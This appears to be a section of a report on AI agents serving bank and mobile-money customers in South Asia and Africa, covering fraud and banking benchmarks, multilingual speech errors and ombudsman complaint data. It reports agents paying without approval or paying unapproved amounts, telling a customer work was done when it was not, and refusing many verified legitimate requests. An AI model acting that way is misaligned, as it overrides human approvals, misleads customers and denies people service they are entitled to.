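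In *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the test, GPT-5.5 succeeds on 37.4% of tasks in a single attempt (pass^1) and on 20.6% in all four of four attempts (pass^4). If its successes were spread evenly over all the tasks, its pass^4 would be only about 2%, so it must complete some tasks fairly consistently and nearly always fail others.

Repeated attempts matter even more with fraud, because a criminal can keep calling where an honest customer who gets a bad answer may give up. If an AI agent stops a particular trick nine times in ten, and each call is independent, it has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten calls. FraudBench's single trials can't measure this risk. Pai and Xian plan to run four trials per scenario, which would help.

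### Mistakes in work for bank staff

An AI agent can lose a customer's money even when no fraudster is involved. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, October 2026) simulated work that agents do for bank employees, such as posting refunds, settling loans and distributing funds. It tested four leading models (OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and xAI's Grok 4.7) on 50 tasks. Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. In half of the tasks, a simulated employee could add information, approve payments and change the instructions during the task.

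The models fully completed 658 of their 1,600 attempts (41%). The rate ranged from 34% to 55%, depending on the model and the type of task.

In one task, the agent had to credit a business customer for returned goods and charge her the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again. The customer ended up $344.20 short in 23 of those attempts. Each step looks reasonable alone, so a monitor that checked each transaction separately would probably have missed the error. The customer would have to notice it herself, which is hard for someone who can't read a statement.

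Rupawalla also examined nine tasks in which the agent needed approval before acting. The agents went ahead in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41. In 31 of these, they acted before anyone had approved the payment, and in the other ten they paid a different amount from the one approved. One agent read that its request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when it had approval for only $43,650. A bank can prevent this error by having its payment software reject any transfer without a matching approval.

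The agents also stopped too early. In the tasks without a simulated employee, they made the right main decision 574 times but left required work undone in 173 of those cases. In another task, an agent told a customer that the bank had released its claim on his truck when it had only sent the request. An agent would make a similar mistake by telling the trader in Kisumu that her money is back before it is.

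The agents were also inconsistent. On the 25 tasks with a simulated employee, Grok completed 22 at least once in eight attempts but none all eight times. GPT-6.1 Sol completed only 14 at least once, but completed five of those every time. A bank that compared only their average scores, 36.5% for Grok and 42.5% for Sol, would miss this difference.

Rupawalla works for a company, Arcanum Labs, and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. Grok also played the employee and GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge, although both were among the models being tested. The judging seems sound, since Claude Opus 5.5, which was also being tested, agreed with about 98% of the verdicts on whether an attempt had fully succeeded. The tasks are harder than most customer service, but the models are also much stronger than those in FraudBench. His conclusion that AI agents shouldn't yet do financial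 work unsupervised seems right for tasks like these.

### Honest customers who fail the checks

Making AI agents more suspicious is the obvious response to FraudBench, but it can also lead them to refuse legitimate requests. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested personal AI agents, which act for a user and not for a bank, in Chinese and English. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, but the model refused 32.1% of legitimate requests even after verification had confirmed that they were genuine.

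MiniMax-M3 refused 51.2% of the legitimate requests, yet attacks on it succeeded twice as often, in 14.3% of cases. More refusals therefore don't guarantee more safety, because a model that refuses more will turn away honest callers and may still miss fraud. A model that is better at telling honest callers from fraudulent ones can improve on both measures.

Honest customers already have trouble proving who they are to AI agents. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) simulated English phone calls to a shop, an airline and a phone company. Identity checks were the main obstacle in the failed calls they examined, because the agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a text conversation in which a shopper gave a username, a postcode and a first name. The agent kept demanding a surname, although the username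 contained it.

A strict check mostly inconveniences honest callers, because nearly all callers are honest. In a hypothetical example where 10,000 people ask an AI agent to change something on an account and 50 are impostors, the other 9,950 must also pass the check.

| Check | Impostors stopped | Honest customers turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 35 of 50 | 1%, or about 100 |
| Strict | 45 of 50 | 5%, or about 500 |

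The strict check stops ten more impostors but turns away about 400 more honest customers, or 40 for each extra impostor stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a failed check. It could be if the honest customers only have to wait ten minutes for a human adviser, but it isn't if they lose access to their only account for a week.

Those customers are also not a random sample. According to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, about 385 million women in low- and middle-income countries don't own a mobile phone, and sharing one remains common in India, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Hussain (2026) reported in *Pakistan’s mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* that 53% of women and 58% of men in Pakistan used mobile internet in 2025, but that the gap in phone ownership remained high. Some of these women presumably go online with a relative's phone. A check that relies on a familiar device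 or a code sent by text message may reject them, or let in whichever relative is holding the phone.

History-dependent safety, which requires an AI agent to remember earlier warning signs, can make it harder to serve honest customers who share a phone. For example, the son of a widow in rural Sindh, Pakistan, might start the conversation on his phone, explain that the account is his mother's, get her date of birth wrong and then pass her the phone. The agent would then have a third party, a failed check and a change of speaker on record. It would be right to be careful, but an honest family might use the service in the same way.

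Honest customers can also be mistaken for money mules, because some of them move other people's money. The treasurer of a village savings group may keep the members' contributions in her own account, and a shopkeeper may receive money for neighbours who have no account. The agents in FraudBench were weakest at spotting mules, so developers will want to make them stricter about suspected mules, and these customers could be among the first harmed.

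Very strict checks can weaken security. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) reports that some blind and low-vision people give their login details or device to someone they trust when they need a government service but can't complete its identity check themselves. A bank that locks out the widow in Sindh may likewise push her to give her son her PIN, which would let him do anything with her account.

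A better option would be to let the customer register a relative as a helper who can look up payments and report problems but can't send money. The bank would then know why the relative is calling, and the customer could keep her PIN to herself. When a customer fails an identity check, the AI agent could ask for a different kind of proof or offer a human adviser instead of repeating the question. None of the tests here shows how well these arrangements work. A relative can also be the thief, so the bank would need to give the customer a private way to remove a helper.

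An operator can measure both how often an AI agent stops fraud and how often it turns away honest customers by pairing each fraud scenario with a similar honest one. The money mule would be paired with the savings-group treasurer, who makes the same transfer but can explain whose money it is and show the group's records. The impostor would be paired with the widow whose son started the call. If stricter instructions lead the agent to stop more fraudsters but also turn away most of the honest customers, it hasn't become any better at telling them apart.

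## Local languages, speech and low literacy

AI agents in the τ-Voice test misheard callers' names even though the callers spoke English. Many customers in Africa and South Asia speak languages with far less text and recorded speech for training AI. They may also mix two languages in a sentence or be unable to read the reply. Each of these problems can lead the agent to take a wrong action or the customer to abandon a complaint, and solving one may not solve the others.

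| Obstacle | Possible wrong action | How a complaint can end |
|---|---|---|
| The model handles the language poorly | It cancels all of a customer's mandates when she meant one | The replies make little sense, so she stops writing |
| The software mishears speech | It sends 50,000 rupees instead of 25,000 | It keeps asking for her phone number until the call ends |
| The customer mixes languages | It stops tomorrow's payment when she was asking about yesterday's | It can't identify her problem and sends her back to the menu |
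| The customer can't read or judge the reply | She approves an amount she can't read | She misses a written request for more details, and the case lapses |

### Working outside English

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated an English test of AI agents into ten languages, including Hindi but none native to Africa. The agents had to find information and make changes in apps on a simulated phone, such as email and a calendar. All seven agents did worse outside English. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English in at least one of three attempts, and an average of 73.6% in the other languages, a gap of nine percentage points. The gap was 14 points on a single attempt, which is all that many customers will give an AI agent.

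Part of that gap comes from the test itself. Caciolai and colleagues examined Claude's extra failures and attributed 55% of the gap to the agent and the rest to faulty translations and an automated judge that rejected good answers. That would leave a real gap of about eight points on a single attempt. Hindi was among the weakest languages, and a bigger model didn't necessarily help. The largest model in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family solved 31.6% of the tasks in English and 9.2% in Hindi.

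The agents handled quantities about as well in other languages as in English. They mostly lost marks by taking the wrong number of actions or wording the final reply badly. Linguists who read some of the logs found that agents did too much in Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, where the grammar gives fewer clues about whether a request covers one thing or several. Hindi can cause the same problem because it has no word for "the". If the tailor in Lucknow types "payment cancel karo", she could mean one payment or several. In English she would probably write "the payment" or "the payments". An agent that guesses wrongly might also cancel her insurance payment.

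*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes a different error, based on results in languages including Hindi and Igbo. The agent chooses the right tool but enters a value in the customer's language where the system accepts only a fixed English one, so the request fails. *BabelArena* (2026), a multilingual test of AI agents, also counts cases where an agent mishandles an English result while working in another language. These errors could be worse for a customer, because software can detect a rejected request and try again but may not detect a reply that changes "pending" to "complete".

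Models also seem to know less about Indian finance in Hindi than in English. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 29 models on questions from Indian exams in finance, law, farming and traditional medicine, and the models generally did better in English. It had more than twice as many English questions as Hindi ones, so the two sets weren't exact translations, and some of the difference in scores may come from the questions. Stronger models have appeared since.

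### Refusals in other languages

Developers do much of their safety training in English. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that such training cut harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of training data but by only 20% in languages with little.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, and on English versions of the same requests. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the models tested.

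| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Writing, African languages | Writing, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Safety training can therefore hold up almost equally well across languages, but it did so only in the strongest model. The two models with the largest gaps in the table are open ones that an operator can run on its own computers. An operator that can't send customers' data to a developer's cloud, as NPCI couldn't, has to choose from that group. (The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same developer as the top scorer, which may have helped Luna's scores but doesn't explain the other models' gaps.)

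A model that writes a language poorly can also seem safer than it is. Azime and colleagues found that models often gave no dangerous help only because their replies were garbled or incomplete, not because they had detected the danger. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports the same problem in Hausa, where refusal rates couldn't distinguish a well-trained model from one too weak in the language to comply. An operator that counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal would therefore overestimate how safe its AI agent is. A later version that writes better Hausa might also give a fraudster more useful help.

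The opposite error is over-refusal, or turning down a legitimate request. The open models in AfriGuard that were worse at telling safe messages from unsafe ones also tended to label more safe messages as unsafe. Fraud complaints are especially at risk, because a victim who writes that a caller wanted her PIN uses many of the same words as the caller.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026), which India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in July, tests whether models answer legitimate questions about payments and identity and refuse harmful ones. For example, a model should explain how to register for UPI but refuse to write a phishing message that poses as a UPI fraud alert. Gemma 2 27B and the Indian model Sarvam-M handled all their questions correctly. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 60%, Llama 3.1 8B 40% and DeepSeek-R1 14B 20%.

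Each of those scores is based on five questions. A model that is right only 55% of the time would get all five right about once in 20 tries. The ministry's summary also lists a combined fairness score of 80% for each of the two leading models, while its results table lists 83.1% and 76.6%.

The single percentage also doesn't show which error a model made. DeepSeek-R1's four failures could have been helping with fraud or refusing ordinary questions about UPI, which an operator would need to correct in opposite ways. The test's design is better than its first results, and it would be very useful to a bank if it had a few hundred questions and separate scores for the two errors.

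A separate safety checker might help in African languages. Azime and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters that performed about as well as some much larger models. NPCI dropped its own checker because of cost, but this one may cost less to run because it is about one-ninetieth the size of FiMI. They trained it on general safety examples, so an operator would have to test it on real questions about payments and fraud before using it.

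### What the word error rate leaves out

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by comparing the software's transcript with what the speaker said:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Word error rate is the number of substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words) divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a customer says the ten-word sentence "Mere khaate se pachees hazaar rupaye Sunita ko bhej do" (send 25,000 rupees from my account to Sunita). If the software transcribes "pachees" (25) as "pachaas" (50), the word error rate is 10% and the payment doubles. If it misses the first three words instead, the rate is 30%, but the payment is still correct.

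*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) measured word error rates for unscripted speech in African languages. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on phone conversations recorded by more than 36,000 people. The regional system in the table is Sahara-v2 for the five African languages and Sarvam Audio for the Indian ones. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

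| Language | Regional system | Gemini 3 Flash | Meta's Omnilingual ASR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Amharic | 25.3 | 24.9 | 32.7 |
| Yoruba | 27.1 | 29.6 | 36.1 |
| Hausa | 28.5 | 26.9 | 50.2 |
| Igbo | 28.7 | 42.5 | 45.9 |
| Hindi | 5.0 | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| Bengali | 6.1 | 12.6 | 22.8 |
| Urdu | 7.0 | 11.9 | 16.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9 | 22.6 | 31.4 |
| Maithili | 24.8 | 30.8 | 48.2 |

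The comparison is fairest within a row, because Voice of India accepts several spellings of a word, which lowers its error rates, and the two tests used different versions of Meta's model. In *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), which used other recordings, Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate of 14.5% in Hindi and 24.7% in Bengali, nearly double its rates here. Awobade and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Sahara-v2, suggest that some systems did well in Swahili because their training data included similar recordings.

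Speech recognition is much less accurate in some languages than in others. A bank could test a service in Swahili or Hindi, get good results and then offer it in Igbo or Maithili, where the software gets about a quarter of the words wrong at best. An operator may also count Bhojpuri and Maithili speakers as Hindi speakers, and the average for Hindi would then hide their problems.

Amazon's system had an error rate of 18.7% on utterances under two seconds and 10.5% on those longer than five seconds, because short utterances give it less context. Customers usually answer confirmation questions very briefly, with "yes" or "fifty", for example. Bhogale and colleagues also found error rates of 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region. Such migrants may well use the phone to send money home.

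Open models vary even more. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 of them on 39 African languages. The best had median error rates of 32% to 34%, but the model in twelfth place had a rate of 96%. The most accurate models were also slow. A version with an error rate of 39% ran about 17 times as fast as one with 34%, so an operator with long phone queues might choose it despite the extra errors.

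*WaxalNet* (2026) reports an error rate of 164% for the widely used Whisper-Large-v3 on Amharic read aloud. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words that nobody said. Another model, which the researchers had trained further on Amharic, had an error rate of 25% on spontaneous speech, which is normally harder. An operator therefore learns very little from a supplier's statement that its software supports Amharic.

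None of these figures shows how often the software gets an amount wrong. Sahara-v2 had a 20.3% error rate on sentences containing a number, but that rate counts mistakes in every word of the sentence. Subedi (2026), in *SpeakPay*, measured whether the transcript would produce the right transaction, which is what a bank needs to know. He trained an older version of Whisper on about 300 recordings of people speaking about payments in Nepali, then tested it on 60 more.

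The training cut the word error rate from 130% to 43%. The software got the type of request, the amount and the recipient all three right in 20 of the 60 recordings, up from one before training. It got the amount right in 54% of the recordings that could be scored for it. It turned 5,000 into 50,000 and 800 into 5,800, perhaps because it interpreted the word for rupees as the number five.

This was a small test by one independent researcher, using recordings from students and staff at one college, and a newer model might do much better. But the wrong amounts look plausible, like the caterer's 50,000 naira, and Subedi concludes that such a system needs a confirmation step. His results also show that an operator can greatly improve the system with a few hundred recordings, which almost any bank could afford.

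Software checks outside the language model can catch some mistakes. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a Hindi voice agent that enrols mothers in a health programme by phone. Ordinary code checks that a phone number has ten digits and that a birth date is in the past. For multiple-choice answers, the language model returns the option's number instead of its text, which avoids sending a Hindi word to a system that expects an English one.

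In simulated calls using recordings by five women, Gemini 3.5 Flash filled in every field correctly when given perfect transcripts. With real speech recognition, it got 87% to 93% of the fields right, depending on the speech software. GLM-5.1's accuracy fell by 41 points with one speech system. Rules that check whether values are valid corrected many errors, but they are less useful for payments. They can reject a nine-digit phone number, but they can't detect that 25,000 rupees was misheard as 50,000, because both are valid amounts.

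FormBharo's rules also end the call if a mother fails several times to give a valid answer to a required question. A health programme worker might enrol her later, but a fraud victim whose call ends this way may lose her money. A bank should therefore transfer the caller to a human adviser at that point.

### Two languages in one sentence

Code-mixing means using two languages in one message. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of how well software sorts customers' messages, includes the Hinglish example "refund status update karo, bank statement me kuch nahi dikha raha" (update the refund status, nothing is showing in the bank statement). The financial terms are English, but the grammar is Hindi. Software that treats the message as English can pick out "refund" and "bank statement" but miss what the customer is saying about them.

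*Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (2025) describes an assistant for Indian investors that Hazarika, Rajpoot and colleagues had designed for English. When they tested it with Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati and messages that mixed languages, its success rate fell by 20% to 45%. It misunderstood requests, then sent the wrong details to its tools and wrote irrelevant replies.

The first fix was to detect the language and use a separate set of instructions for each. A small general-purpose model identified Hinglish correctly in 85% of ordinary messages but only 64% of financial ones, probably because so many financial terms are English. A model trained on Indian languages reached 96%. Even then, the assistant often failed on questions that mixed Hindi and English, such as "mera equity exposure kitna hai?" (what is my equity exposure?).

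Hazarika and colleagues report that success rates matched those for English once the agent rewrote every message in plain English before choosing a tool, then replied in the customer's own language. They don't give scores by language. In a trial with more than 500 users, people completed 70% of tasks with the new version and 58% with the English-only one. The paper's conclusion puts the increase at 41%, but the figures in its table give a relative increase of 21%.

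Rewriting a message in English can hide an ambiguity, which is a drawback for payments. The Hindi word "kal" means both yesterday and tomorrow. If the tailor types only "kal ka payment", the English version has to use one or the other, and every later step relies on that choice. A wrong guess in a question about investment funds wastes a few seconds, but here the AI agent could look up yesterday's payment while tomorrow's goes through. The agent should keep her original words and ask which day she means.

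FiMI works on Hinglish directly, which avoids the extra translation, but without separate Hinglish scores it is hard to say which approach is better.

Hazarika and colleagues also reviewed 100 failed or poor conversations. In one example, a user asked in Hinglish for safe funds and their costs, and the assistant named only the funds. A customer could easily complain about a missing refund and ask to stop a mandate in the same message. If the AI agent deals only with the refund, she may assume it has done both.

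Some of the Hindi replies were correct but too formal. Someone who says "refund" in everyday speech may not recognise "dhanvaapsi", the formal Hindi word for it, and so may not know what to do.

### What people with little schooling could do

The closest field evidence comes from surveys, health and farming. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared ways of surveying 315 married women in four rural districts of northern India in late 2025. Of the women, 38% had no formal schooling and 44% had only primary education. The women answered ten questions, which became more personal towards the end.

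| Method | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| A volunteer reads out a paper questionnaire | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 51% |
| Spoken questions in a web browser | 68% |
| Automated phone call | 74% |
| Phone call with a more adaptive AI system | 83% |
| The same, with local forms of address and listening sounds | 89% |

The adaptive system spoke slowly, explained unclear questions and reminded the women that they could skip any question. The last version added sounds such as "hmm" to show that it was listening.

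An automated phone call did much better than a person reading aloud, even though neither required the women to read. Privacy may explain part of the difference, because the questions covered menstruation and contraception. A customer who is ashamed of having told a caller her PIN might also find it easier to tell a machine than a person.

The figures probably overstate the benefit for banking. Each volunteer used only one method, with three or four volunteers per method, and Maurya didn't assign the methods at random, so a few especially good volunteers could have raised a method's score. The study also counted whether the women answered, not whether the software recorded their answers correctly. Women who can give their age may not know the transaction code that a bank asks for.

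Older research on voice menus supports a similar conclusion. Dalmia and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which people with low literacy completed more tasks with a carefully designed speech system than by pressing keys, and a 2010 study in which users preferred keys to poor speech recognition. One possible explanation for both results is that speech helps only when the software recognizes it accurately.

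*Kissan-Dost* (2026) reports that a farming chatbot on WhatsApp worked for users regardless of how well they could read. The evidence is mostly interviews, and one of the people quoted is a farm manager describing what "an ordinary person who hasn't studied" would need. Subedi's payment app is for people who are blind or have low vision, but there is even less evidence from them. He tried an early version with three to five sighted volunteers in blindfolds, with mixed success.

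Customers who can use an AI agent may still be unable to judge its answers. *ASHABot* (2024), a study of a chatbot for community health workers in India, cites research showing that people with little digital experience often rely too heavily on conversational software. It recommends showing users examples of invented answers and prompting them to check important information with an expert. A bank customer would find checking harder, because the AI agent may have replaced the only expert she could ask.

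Many people solve this problem by asking someone else for help, CGAP's surveys found. Every woman in Maurya's survey had a volunteer to assist her, so the results don't show how many would have managed alone. A relative or cash agent who helps can steal from the customer, but can also notice when the screen shows the wrong amount. If a voice agent lets customers manage alone, helpers can no longer steal from them or catch such errors.

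### Wider access and hidden errors

Suppose that 1,000 customers who read poorly have each sent money to a wrong number. With a written form, 500 of them file a complaint, all with the correct details. With a voice agent, 800 file one, but the software records a wrong amount or number for one in ten. That leaves 720 correct complaints instead of 500. The other 80 customers believe that the company is looking for their money, but it may be looking for a payment that doesn't exist.

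These numbers are invented, but the benefit seems likely to outweigh the harm for complaints, because the operator can find many of the errors itself. The payment has already happened, so the operator's records contain the true amount. If a customer's complaint matches nothing in her account, the AI agent can read out her recent payments and ask which one she means.

A new payment differs from a complaint because only the customer knows the right amount. If the software wrongly transcribes the amount as 50,000, the bank has no record to check it against, and a customer who can't read the screen has to catch the mistake by ear. The argument that voice agents hide errors from the people least able to notice them is therefore much stronger for payments. An operator could reasonably accept complaints by voice in a language before it accepts payments that way.

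Asking the customer to repeat the amount would catch some errors, but software that confuses "pachees" with "pachaas" once may well do it again. Entering the amount on the phone's keypad avoids the problem. Even the cheapest phones have a keypad, and many people who can't read a sentence can recognise digits. The customer could say whom she wants to pay and what for, then press 2, 5, 0, 0, 0.

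## What complaint and fraud records show

Customers with unresolved complaints can sometimes take them to an ombudsman, an official who settles disputes between banks and their customers free of charge. Ombudsmen publish counts of the complaints they receive, so their reports are an obvious place to look for harm done by AI agents. The counts below come from India and Pakistan, and neither country has a complaint category for cases handled by an AI system. The counts mostly concern banks, so they are weaker evidence about mobile money in Kenya or Nigeria.

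### India: 1.3 million complaints, 94,000 settlements

The Reserve Bank of India's ombudsman scheme received 14% more complaints in the year to March 2025 than in the year before, according to the bank's *Annual Report of Ombudsman Scheme, 2024-25* (2025). Most of that year's complaints did not reach an ombudsman's office.

| What happened to the complaints | Number |
|---|---|
| Received by the whole scheme | 1,334,244 |
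| Closed automatically by the online portal | 245,459 |
| Closed at the central processing centre | 776,336 |
| Still waiting at that centre at the end of the year | 16,128 |
| Received by an ombudsman's office | 296,321 |
| Accepted as valid and closed there | 180,621 |
| Settled in the customer's favour | 93,752 |
| Rejected | 78,323 |

The last three rows include some cases from the previous year. Customers withdrew another 8,510 complaints, and the ombudsmen issued formal orders in only 36 cases.

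Settlements come to about 7% of the complaints received, but that is not a success rate because the 1.33 million complaints include duplicates and over 200,000 addressed to other authorities. More than 400,000 came from people who had not yet complained to their bank, which they must do before the ombudsman will act. The banks may have resolved many of those cases afterwards.

This last rule could cause problems for people who have dealt with an AI agent. Suppose the tailor in Lucknow spends twenty minutes telling her bank's AI agent about a 299-rupee charge she tried to stop, and reasonably thinks she has complained. If the agent logged the conversation as a question, she has no complaint number, and the ombudsman scheme may close her case on the grounds that she didn't complain to the bank first.

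RBI's complaint portal automatically closed about 57% of the complaints people filed through it, using fixed grounds such as duplication or a pending court case. RBI doesn't report how many of those closures were mistakes. One of the grounds is that a third person filed the complaint without authorisation, which could affect customers who can't read and ask a relative to write for them. The ombudsmen's offices separately closed 1,970 complaints for improper representation, up from 608 two years earlier.

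RBI's report doesn't give an average time to resolution, but dividing the number of cases waiting by the number closed per day gives a rough estimate. The newer figures in Business Standard's *Banks account for 79% of RBI Ombudsman complaints; NBFC grievances rise* (2026) imply that the ombudsmen's offices had an average of about 18,000 cases waiting in the year to March 2026 and closed about 1,030 a day, so the average wait was around 17 days. Valid complaints would take longer, since the offices can close invalid ones quickly. Customers may also have waited 30 days for their bank to reply before going to the ombudsman. Outlook Money reported that RBI planned a two-month drive from January 2026 to clear complaints more than a month old, which probably helped reduce the backlog.

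The offices received 367,855 complaints that year, 24% more than the year before. Part of the rise may come from co-operative banks that joined the scheme in November 2025. Customers won settlements in 48% of the valid complaints, and the ombudsmen rejected 45%, mainly because they found nothing wrong with the service.

Those outcomes continue a decline in the share of all closed complaints that the offices settled, from 41% in 2022-23 to 39%, then 32%, and about 28% in 2025-26. A growing proportion of complaints are invalid, and customers also win fewer of the valid ones. Banks may be settling the clear cases themselves and leaving the doubtful ones for the ombudsman, or they may be contesting more, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

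### Which problems the categories pick up

Loans made up 32% of the complaints to India's ombudsmen in 2025-26, credit cards 18% and deposit accounts 16%, according to IANS's *Complaints against NBFCs jump 43.54 per cent in FY 26* (2026). Payments are less prominent in these figures than in a separate RBI study of what customers were complaining about, where digital payments and failed transactions came first, with 21.6% of the complaints analysed.

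The two lists probably differ because the official one mostly sorts complaints by product. A UPI payment that left a savings account and never arrived could be filed under electronic banking or deposit accounts. Anyone using the official categories to trace the effects of an AI agent like UPI Help could miss a good part of the relevant complaints.

Shifting complaints from one category to another can also look like a real change in customers' problems. According to RBI's 2024-25 report, complaints about mobile and electronic banking fell by almost 13% in a year, even though digital payments were growing quickly. Complaints of this kind against banks fell by 7,664, while complaints against banks about "other products and services" rose by 7,684.

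This could be a coincidence, because several other categories changed by similar amounts. It could also mean that staff moved one type of complaint to another heading. A bank that had launched an AI agent that year could have cited the 13% fall as evidence that the agent worked.

### Who gets as far as an ombudsman

RBI also publishes the number of digital complaints per thousand digital transactions. The figures are very small, so they are easier to read per million.

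| Type of Indian bank | Ombudsman complaints per million digital transactions, 2024-25 |
|---|---|
| Foreign banks | 2.40 |
| Small finance banks | 0.66 |
| Private banks | 0.48 |
| Public-sector banks | 0.18 |
| Payments banks | 0.17 |

Customers of foreign banks complained 14 times as often as customers of payments banks, which offer small, simple accounts and can't lend. Foreign banks' payments probably don't go wrong 14 times as often. Their customers tend to be richer and make larger payments, so each loss is more worth pursuing, and they are more likely to know that an ombudsman exists and to be comfortable writing to one.

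Rural areas accounted for 10% of the complaints and the largest cities for 46%. RBI surveyed people in villages and small towns to find out why they complain so little, so it evidently considers the rural figure too low. Its report gives none of the survey's numbers. Senior citizens made about 2% of individuals' complaints.

Few customers can complain by speaking. About 91% of complaints to the ombudsmen's offices arrived online or by email, and nearly all the rest were letters. RBI's telephone helpline explains how to file a complaint, and 93% of the calls for its staff were in Hindi or a regional language. An AI agent that took down spoken complaints and filed them correctly could be very useful, particularly because the offices closed 14,642 complaints for incomplete information.

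Small losses would still be a problem because each complaint costs an ombudsman's office an average of 1,582 rupees to handle, more than five times what the tailor lost. The scheme can deal with some cases like hers, but using it for most of them would be expensive.

### Pakistan: a longer wait

The *Annual Report 2025* of Banking Mohtasib Pakistan, the country's banking ombudsman, records 35,130 new complaints in 2025, 15% more than in 2024. The office closed 36,280 complaints, including older ones, and 12,643 were still open at the end of the year. The method used above for India gives an average of about 133 days per case. According to the report, fraud cases often take longer than others.

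The office resolved 32,002 complaints "amicably" and decided 1,973 by formal order. It closed the remaining 2,305 for reasons such as missing information or lack of jurisdiction. Customers received 1.88 billion Pakistani rupees in all, an average of about 55,000 per complaint resolved or decided.

Pakistan's 88% can't be compared with India's 28%. Pakistan's figure counts amicable resolutions, which don't necessarily favour the customer, while India's counts only settlements in the customer's favour. India's total also includes far more invalid complaints.

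The categories are closer to the subject of AI agents than India's, because fraud has its own heading.

| Category | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, mobile and digital banking | 4,037 | 5,345 | +32% |
| Blocked or dormant accounts and related problems | 2,266 | 4,766 | +110% |
| Fraud | 3,489 | 4,615 | +32% |
| Poor service and delays | 2,144 | 3,596 | +68% |
| Cash machines | 2,138 | 1,839 | −14% |

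Bank customers made another 7,342 complaints in 2025 through the prime minister's complaints app, but the report doesn't sort these by subject. If they covered the same mix of subjects as the other complaints, the totals for fraud and digital banking would be about a quarter higher.

The fastest growth is in complaints about accounts, including blocked ones. A smaller figure from India may be related. Ombudsmen's offices there turned away 5,292 complaints in 2024-25 because the bank had acted on a law-enforcement agency's orders, up from 1,153 two years earlier. Many probably concerned accounts frozen during fraud investigations. Some of the customers were no doubt money mules, but others may have been more like the savings-group treasurer, and an ombudsman can't always help them.

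The widow in rural Sindh might not be able to take a complaint to the Mohtasib. His office has no authority over microfinance banks, and Pakistan's best-known mobile-money services, Easypaisa and JazzCash, both developed inside such banks. He has asked for that authority. At his office's anniversary conference, Ishrat Husain, a former governor of the central bank, urged him to reach smaller towns and rural areas, where Husain said banking problems are often worse than in big cities.

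In his report, the Mohtasib also told banks that the staff they send to hearings are often too junior to agree a settlement and "mostly are clueless about the case". Escalating a complaint from a chatbot to a human adviser may therefore not help the customer if the adviser has no authority and hasn't read the file.

### How little stolen money comes back

Fraud losses measure harm more directly than complaint counts, which include everything from rude staff to emptied accounts. Business Today's *Digital payment frauds* (2026) reports that Indian digital payment frauds involved 35.88 billion rupees between the financial year 2021-22 and September 2025. Only 6.66% of that amount, about 2.4 billion rupees, was recovered.

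The low rate fits the case of a wrong-number payment in Kisumu, in which the money was gone within ten minutes. It doesn't show how much victims lost in the end, because a bank can compensate a customer from its own funds. It also covers only reported fraud.

The recovery rate could still be a better test of an AI agent than the number of complaints. It should rise if the agent gets holds placed sooner. But an operator would have to compare similar cases, because an agent that makes reporting easier will also bring in reports of old losses that nobody could recover, and these would lower the rate even if the agent was doing well.

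### From a loss to a recorded complaint

Most losses never appear in these figures. The table follows 10,000 hypothetical customers of an Indian bank who have lost money or access to it. The numbers down to the regulator are invented, and the last three use the ombudsman scheme's rates for 2024-25.

| Stage | Customers left | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Suffers a loss | 10,000 | |
| Notices it | 8,000 | They can't read the statement or don't check it |
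| Contacts the bank | 4,000 | The sum is small, or they blame themselves |
| Has a complaint on record | 3,000 | The bank treats the problem as a question, or they give up |
| Is unhappy with the outcome | 1,800 | The bank solves the problem |
| Goes to the regulator | 90 | They don't know they can, or have had enough |
| Reaches an ombudsman's office | 20 | They fall foul of a procedural rule |
| Has the complaint accepted | 12 | The office finds it invalid |
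| Gets a settlement | 6 | The ombudsman rejects it, or they withdraw |

On these assumptions, an ombudsman's office sees one in 500 losses. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, mainly because the share of unhappy customers who go to the regulator is a guess.

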